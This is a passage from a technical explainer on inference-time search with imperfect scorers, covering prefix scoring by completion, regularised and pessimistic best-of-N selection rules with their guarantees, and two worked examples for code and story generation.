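Sun and colleagues also had the verifier report problems while an agent was still working. The agent then solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long, and they did not test the plain agent with the same extra time. The verifier is again a shared scorer here, because it both steers the work and judges the result. The final results came from the benchmark's own tests, so the verifier's errors did not distort the measured gain.

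### Relying less on prefix scores

Another approach uses the same model to score only complete responses, not prefixes. The base policy completes each prefix several times, and the average of the model's scores for those completions becomes the prefix's value. With enough completions, this average matches the score that a consistent scorer would give the prefix. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't reduce any error in the final scores.

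This takes a lot of compute. A search with 64 candidates at each of ten steps generates 640 steps, and completing every candidate once adds 64 × (9 + 8 + … + 0), or 2,880, more steps.

Yu and colleagues tested their two variants at several settings. The first selects prefixes randomly, and a higher T makes the selection more random. The second generates one completion per prefix, and λ is the weight of the completed response's score relative to the prefix score. The table shows the percentage-point gain in how often the search kept a prefix that could still lead to a correct answer.

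| Change | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Level 4, not in training | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, T = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random selection, T = 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random selection, T = 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Completion, λ = 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Completion, λ = 0.75 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Completion, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

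Random selection adds no compute and did better than completions on everything except GSM8K, where the two were about equal. On problems unlike the training data, giving the scores almost no weight worked about as well as giving them mild weight. These gains are most useful when an exact checker makes the final choice, because the scorer used in the search may still reject a correct response if it makes that choice.

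### Selection rules that limit trust in the score

Changing the final selection rule can also guard against scoring errors without adding a model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a regularised form of best-of-N that draws N responses and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. A bad response is then at most about M times as likely as under the base policy, whereas standard best-of-N can make it up to N times as likely.

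Their guarantee concerns the win rate, the chance that the returned response is truly better than a new one sampled from the base policy. If the scorer misranks a fraction ε of pairs, the resulting loss is of order Mε. For ordinary best-of-N, the loss is of order Nε, up to a logarithmic factor.

The developer still has to choose M well. In the earlier example, where the top 5% of scores belonged to worthless responses, best-of-N achieved at most 0.62. With a large pool, the new rule achieves 0.68 for M = 4, about 0.46 for M = 10 and 0 for M = 20, because the top twentieth is entirely worthless. Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-N is close to optimal for the win rate if N is well chosen, so the advantage of their rule is that drawing too many samples does no harm.

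Pessimistic selection, the cautious rule of Huang and colleagues, gives each candidate a probability proportional to

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\text{score}-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ is set so that the average weight is 1. For four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, β = 0.4 gives the best one a probability of 44% and the worst one 6%. With β = 0.1, the best gets 75%, the second best 25% and the others nothing.

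Wachi and colleagues prove a limit for this rule when it follows an imperfect filter. If a share κ of the accepted responses is bad, the chance of returning a bad one is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{R}{\beta}\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

where R is the range of the scores. For κ = 1% and R/β = 4, this is 21%. That is a weak guarantee, but it holds for any number of samples, while ordinary best-of-N can approach 100%.

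Neither rule is always safer. With the better of their two reward models and 256 samples, Wachi and colleagues found unsafe results in 8.7% of cases under the pessimistic rule and 6.8% under ordinary best-of-N. If the highest-scoring responses are in fact the best, the pessimistic rule discards some of them.

Both sets of proofs also assume independent samples. A guided search that applied the first rule at every step with M = 2 could still make a response about 1,000 times as likely over ten steps.

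### Two worked decisions

Suppose a developer has a test suite, a shared scorer and a model that writes programs. The developer should use the tests to make the final choice, and can use the scorer to guide the search if the ablation shows a gain. If each test run takes a lot of time or compute, the developer can also use the scores to choose which programs to test first. The scorer's calibration matters little here, because no decision depends on the size of the score.

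Extra effort is better spent on the tests. Suppose one in six passing programs is wrong. If a second set of tests, using extreme inputs for instance, catches 80% of the wrong ones, about one in 26 of the remaining programs is wrong. If several programs still pass, the developer can run them on new inputs and return one from the largest group that gives the same outputs. If none passes, the system should report that instead of returning the program with the highest score.

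Suppose the task is to write short stories, and the developer has only a preference model trained on complete ones. No program can check a story or group matching stories for a majority vote. The preference model's scores for unfinished stories have no defined meaning, so the developer should start with independent samples and score only complete stories. Fixed score thresholds are also risky, because the same score can correspond to different ranks on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) found this by comparing the scores and ranks of 100 responses to each of ten prompts.

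The number of samples then depends on what readers prefer. The preference model scores the best of four stories above a fresh one 80% of the time, and the best of 16 above a fresh one 94% of the time. If readers prefer the selected story in 62% of comparisons with four samples and 60% with 16, the larger pool hasn't visibly helped. With 400 comparisons for each, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the results don't show that it hurt either. The developer should stay with four samples, or draw 16 and return one of the top four at random. A second preference model, with a different base model and different training data, is worth adding if readers prefer its choices.
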